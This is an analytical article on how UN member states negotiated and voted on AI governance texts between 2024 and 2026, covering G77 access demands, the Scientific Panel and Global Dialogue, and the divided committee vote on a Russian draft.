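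Negotiators left out or dropped other requests. None of the four drafts mentioned sanctions in its AI section. The April draft had suggested that progress reports might cover financial pledges, but the May draft omitted this. The negotiators also did not say which states would have to provide the help. The G77 did not seem alarmed at the time. In response to the May draft, it noted that the text included several of the group's main points and praised the cut from more than 70 pages to 13.

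### How American, European and Chinese aims compared

China's position overlapped most with the G77's. Both wanted a central UN role and equal access, and China's complaint about countries obstructing others' technology resembled the group's complaint about coercive measures. In October 2023 China had also supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, which went further than the group did. But as an AI exporter, China had less to gain from unconditional technology transfer.

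The United States preferred voluntary standards and a large role for companies and civil society. The July wording on private investment and "all relevant stakeholders" fits that approach, but this does not prove that American negotiators wrote it. In the Security Council, the United States had also warned governments not to use AI to censor or repress people. The G77 did not raise this concern in its statements on AI in the Compact talks.

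The EU had already begun to regulate AI at home. Its 2023 submission to the Compact emphasised human rights and the involvement of companies, engineers and civil society in running the internet. In the Council debate, France called the UN an "irreplaceable framework", and Malta wanted a global agreement on standards for responsible AI. The Europeans were more comfortable than Washington with common rules, but wanted them mainly for protection. Access came up in all three positions, but they differed over what should come first. The G77 gave priority to money and technology, which was the most expensive of the three options.

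### Russia's amendment

On 22 September 2024, the day the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future and its annex, the Global Digital Compact, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact. The amendment would have added that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on it. The Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia.

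The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote. The 143 states that voted with the Congo voted to close the negotiations. Their votes show that few states wanted to reopen the package, but they do not measure support for the AI section, which the amendment did not target. Many of these states also agree with Russia about sovereignty, and the G77 had asked in April for the Compact's follow-up to respect it.

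### What happened to the money

Guterres published his report on voluntary financing in July 2025, and the G77 welcomed it in January 2026. The group again asked for "adequate financing, capacity-building, and technology transfer", in particular from developed to developing countries, and its requests had barely changed in two years.

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a Global Fund, thirty times the amount that negotiators had removed from the Compact. He wanted it to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. In July 2026 he was still promising recommendations on the fund, so governments did not yet have a fund to pay into. It is unclear whether any of them had committed a specific sum by late 2026. They may also be paying for AI training through their ordinary aid programmes, which would not show up in a search for pledges to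 the fund.

Much smaller amounts were hard to find too, as Zambia's complaint about funding for the next Global Dialogue shows.

### 128 speeches about AI

At the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, where leaders set out their countries' priorities, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights, Xinhua reported, citing the closing remarks of the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman. Rahman said that many speakers had treated AI as a question of governance, and that rules for AI must be "attentive to the needs of developing countries" and prevent a new divide.

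The rise from five delegations in 2022 to 128 four years later partly reflects AI's growing fame, since the 2022 debate took place two months before the release of ChatGPT. The total of 194 exceeds the UN's membership because some non-members speak, and the 128 may include a few of them.

A count of speeches treats a passing sentence the same as a detailed proposal. It does not distinguish a president who wants cheaper computing power from one who fears disinformation, or show whether either would accept a UN body with real authority. Rahman's summary has a similar weakness, since his job was to find what the speakers had in common. Two months after those speeches, the same governments divided over the Russian draft.

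## How states voted on AI texts in 2025 and 2026

Between August 2025 and November 2026, UN member states took four decisions connected with AI and development. They took one without a vote, and almost no state other than the United States opposed two others. The fourth, on a Russian draft, divided the membership.

| Date | Decision | Yes–no–abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | No vote |
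| 26 November 2025 | Second Committee approves a text on information technology for development | 174–2–1 |
| 12 February 2026 | Assembly appoints the panel's members | 117–2–2 |
| 24 November 2026 | Second Committee approves the Russian draft on AI governance | 79–57–47 (or 42) |

### The compromise of August 2025

In the Global Digital Compact, states promised a panel and a dialogue on AI but left their design to later talks, which Spain and Costa Rica led. Those talks produced resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, a panel of 40 experts assesses the risks, opportunities and effects of AI and presents a report each year at the Global Dialogue, which the United Nations scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

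Negotiators disagreed about what the Dialogue should produce. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, by the civil-society digital policy project CADE, traces the changes. An early draft provided for an Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The next draft replaced the resolution with negotiations between governments on a declaration of "common understandings". In the final text, the Dialogue only feeds into a planned review of the Compact and into later talks, so governments agreed to discuss AI every year without negotiating a text each time.

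Iraq, speaking for the G77, said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but that this did not mean it was retreating on capacity-building or on participation in AI governance. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus. According to the United Nations, Denmark also stressed the panel's scientific independence and the role of participants from outside government. Both blocs expected developing countries to benefit, but the G77 wanted those countries' governments to have a larger role, while the EU wanted to protect the panel's experts from government influence.

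According to a United Nations transcript, the Dialogue's planned themes included access to AI applications, skills in high-performance computing, and open-source software and AI models. But the resolution asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources", so it provided no new money.

The United States did not ask for a vote on the AI text. At the same meeting, it asked for one on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against. Since it was willing to force a vote that day, it must have considered the AI text either tolerable or not worth contesting.

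### American opposition

Three months later the United States told the Second Committee that it would disengage from most of the committee's resolutions. Its delegate complained that many of them "recycle the same contentious issues year after year", according to a United Nations transcript. The next day the United States voted against the text on information and communications technology for development.

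The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) records that Argentina and the United States voted no, Israel abstained, and 174 states, including China, Russia and all 27 EU members, voted in favour. The text covers digital technology as a whole, and the United States was opposing most of the committee's work at the time, so the US vote is weak evidence of its views on AI. Argentina had a more specific reason to object. Its delegate had reminded the committee that the country had withdrawn from the Pact for the Future and its annexes, which include the Global Digital Compact.

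The American objection in February 2026 was about AI. The Secretary-General had recommended 40 people for the Scientific Panel, and the Assembly would normally have appointed them without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also accused it of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Her objection went well beyond the choice of experts, although she directed it at the panel "as currently constituted".

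Replying for the G77, Uruguay regretted the vote and repeated the group's request for international frameworks that guarantee "the fair inclusion of developing countries". In a related argument for the panel, António Guterres said independent scientific advice would let governments take part on an equal footing whatever their technological capacity (Newsday, 2026). This is a fourth kind of access, to expert knowledge about AI, and it costs less to provide than computing power.

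Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the panel's appointment. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) also records abstentions by Tunisia and Ukraine. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying he helped manage a large state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. The 117 votes in favour probably understate support, since 72 member states did not vote.

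The United States did not have a stable group of allies in these votes. Argentina voted against the technology text but not the panel, and Paraguay did the reverse. Israel, which had abstained on the technology text, joined an EU statement welcoming the panel.

### What Russia proposed

Russia brought its draft to the Second Committee in the autumn of 2026, after the first Global Dialogue. The draft has 13 paragraphs, in which the Assembly would take stock of the first year of the panel and the Dialogue and confirm member states' support for both. It excludes military AI. Its sentence on respecting, protecting and promoting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems closely follows the American-led resolution of 2024.

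The Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reports that the parts on development cover technological capacity, technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, "digital sovereignty" and the digital divide. Most of these subjects were in earlier UN texts. "Digital sovereignty" is vaguer, and different governments may take it to mean hosting their own data or controlling what their citizens see online.

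Russia's mission described the draft as confirming a "central coordinating role" for the UN in the global discussion of AI. EconoTimes, drawing on a UN press release, describes a more modest role of bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. If Russia's description is accurate, the draft would restore the word "central", which negotiators removed from the Compact in 2024.

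Only four states co-sponsored the draft: Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, as Stepunin (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta. The Chinese-led resolution of 2024 had 143 sponsors. All four except Burkina Faso had also been among the six states that voted with Russia on its amendment to the Pact for the Future. Russia therefore began with little visible support beyond its usual partners, but it later won votes from Brazil, Egypt, India and Qatar, as well as China and Iran. In 2024, India had sponsored the American text but not the Chinese one.

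### The objections and the replies

According to Russia, some states complained during the talks that it was creating a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs, and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said his delegation had removed the most problematic passages and accepted proposals from several regional groups.

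The changes did not satisfy the main critics. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed the subject. Ireland was probably referring to the bargain of August 2025, under which the Dialogue would feed into the review of the Compact. A resolution that drew its own conclusions from the first Dialogue would preempt that review and bring back some of the negotiation between governments that the final 2025 text had left out.

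The United Kingdom said the need for a vote showed a lack of consensus. This is true but circular, because the United Kingdom was one of the states withholding consensus. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. This was probably about open-source AI, given the complaints during the negotiations. If so, it is the only reported objection that directly concerns access. A developing country that adapts an open model can keep using it even if the developer later changes its prices or leaves the market. But UN support for open models helps the competitors of companies that sell access to closed ones. Yet the Assembly had already adopted the Compact, which promoted open models, without a vote.

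Russia answered that the draft did not duplicate existing processes. After the vote, Chumakov said that Moscow had not wanted to break the consensus on AI, but that some states opposed prioritizing help for developing countries. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), he accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions, above all on technology sharing and development aid. As the sponsor of a divisive text, he had an interest in describing its opponents as unwilling to help poorer countries. In the reported statements, no Western government objects to aid or technology transfer, though governments do not always give their real reasons.

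Developing countries differed in their support for the draft. Cuba defended the draft and its call for developing countries to have a meaningful role in AI. Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the Assembly's mandates for the panel and the Dialogue, a concern close to the EU's. Zambia abstained because the second Dialogue lacked funding. It had been an early sponsor of both 2024 resolutions, and its ambassador had helped to run the talks on the Compact, so it probably did not abstain out of indifference to AI.

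### Counting the votes

Sources differ on the number of abstentions, though the difference does not affect the result. EconoTimes gives 47, and the Russian reports give 42. EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution on the same day, so it could have copied the wrong number. But turnout slightly favours 47, because that figure would put participation in the AI vote at 183 states rather than 178, and 183 also took part in a vote that day on sand and dust storms.

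The vote took place no later than 24 November. EconoTimes dates it to the 25th, but Sputnik published the result at 04:49 GMT that day, when it was still the 24th in New York.

No full roll call for the Russian draft appears to be public yet, but the reports identify enough states to compare with the committee's votes a year earlier:

| | Information technology, 2025 | Trade, 2025 | Russian AI draft, 2026 |
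|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No |
| EU members | All 27 yes | All 27 abstained | No (Ireland spoke for the EU) |
| Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom | Yes | Abstained | No |
| Paraguay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico, Qatar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zambia | Yes | Did not vote, but meant to vote yes | Abstained |

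If every EU member voted no, the table accounts for 36 of the 57 votes against. The vote on the G77's 2025 resolution on external debt gives some idea of who cast the other 21. Not counting Grenada, which voted no by mistake, 51 states abstained or voted no on that resolution, nearly all of them Western countries or their close partners. Even if all 51 opposed the Russian draft, six more votes against it must have come from states that had supported the G77 on debt or missed that vote. In that case, all the abstentions came from such states too.

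The Russian draft also received few votes in favour by the committee's standards. In November 2025, the G77's resolutions on trade, debt and economic coercion each received between 123 and 126. The 2026 trade resolution received 134 on the same day that the Russian draft received 79, so at least 55 states voted yes on trade but not on AI. The 79 included Russia and Belarus, which are outside the G77. At most 77 of the group's 134 members therefore supported the draft, even though it contained much of what the group had been requesting since 2024.

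### Why the EU supported the panel but not the draft

In February the EU had to decide only whether to appoint 40 experts to the panel, whose rules it had already accepted. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, asked the experts to protect the panel's excellence and independence. The United Kingdom wanted them to agree among themselves how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

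In November the same governments considered a text under which states would assess the panel and the Dialogue and attach their own priorities to them. A government that valued the panel's independence could support the appointments and reject this text, so the European position seems consistent.

Unusually, the EU voted against the Russian draft instead of abstaining, even though the draft supported a panel the EU liked. In November 2025 it had tried to remove four paragraphs from the G77's trade resolution, including some that it considered an unfair attack on its carbon border charge. It lost by 103 votes to 54, but all 27 members then abstained on the whole text rather than opposing it. One explanation for the difference is that EU governments thought the Russian draft would do lasting damage to the Dialogue. Another is that opposing Russia does the EU less diplomatic harm than opposing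 the G77.

### Access, procedure or Russia

The draft may well have lost votes because Russia sponsored it. The Chinese-led resolution also supported technology transfer and capacity-building, and the United Kingdom and every EU member except Lithuania sponsored it in 2024. But the sponsor was not the only difference. China's text did not address the panel or the Dialogue, which did not exist yet, and the United States was still willing to join a consensus on AI. Nor does every text linked to Russia fail in this way. The August 2025 resolution on the Commonwealth of Independent States, of which Russia is the largest member, passed by 114 votes to 1 with 19 abstentions, though it was a routine update and Tajikistan presented it.

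The votes of developing countries are the best reason to doubt that the division was simply about access. If they had seen the draft as a choice between sharing AI and leaving it to a few rich countries, most would presumably have supported it, as they did the trade resolution. A state could even abstain because it cared about access, as Zambia did.

A state could also vote no and still want international rules. In September 2026, two months before voting against the Russian draft, Norway joined Finland in leading a 22-country declaration on human control of AI. According to Mills, the declaration called for compulsory testing of the most advanced systems before release and suggested that governments might create an international watchdog like the IAEA. China, the United Kingdom and the United States did not sign. Mills misreports some other figures, so these details may be inaccurate, but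 Norway evidently wanted more international oversight of AI than the Russian draft offered.

The American vote is the hardest to interpret. The United States also opposed several other development texts on 24 November, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). It would probably have voted against almost any UN text on AI governance, regardless of who sponsored it.

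States divide differently over military AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the United States and Russia both opposed resolutions on military AI in late 2025, and the Assembly adopted a new text on AI in nuclear command systems.

The plenary is due to consider the Russian draft in December 2026. The plenary vote could provide better evidence than the committee vote, because the Assembly's rules allow a state to request a separate vote on part of a text. A vote on the technology transfer paragraph alone would come much closer to measuring disagreement over access.

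### China's route outside the Assembly

China voted for the Russian draft, but it could also pursue the same aims through its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which Mills describes as a place to coordinate policy and build capacity, particularly for developing countries. In October 2026 China also called for more open-source cooperation to give countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America access to advanced AI.

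An organisation of this kind would not need a majority in the Assembly, since interested states could join on their own. China could offer them training or models without settling the argument over the UN's mandate. For a country such as Zambia, that might be more useful than another resolution, if it came with money. But members would depend on the country with the most to give, and they would gain no influence over American companies or rules. In February 2026 China was also still working through the UN, urging the Scientific Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".
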